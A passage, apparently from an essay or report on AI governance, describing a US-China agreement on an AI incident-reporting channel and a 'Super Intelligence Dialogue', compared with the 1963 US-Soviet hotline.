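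The United States and China also began to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Chinese officials called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, dated the announcement to 25 September and reported that the next exchange was due by November. The closest precedent may be the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave the two governments a way to avoid accidental war, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.
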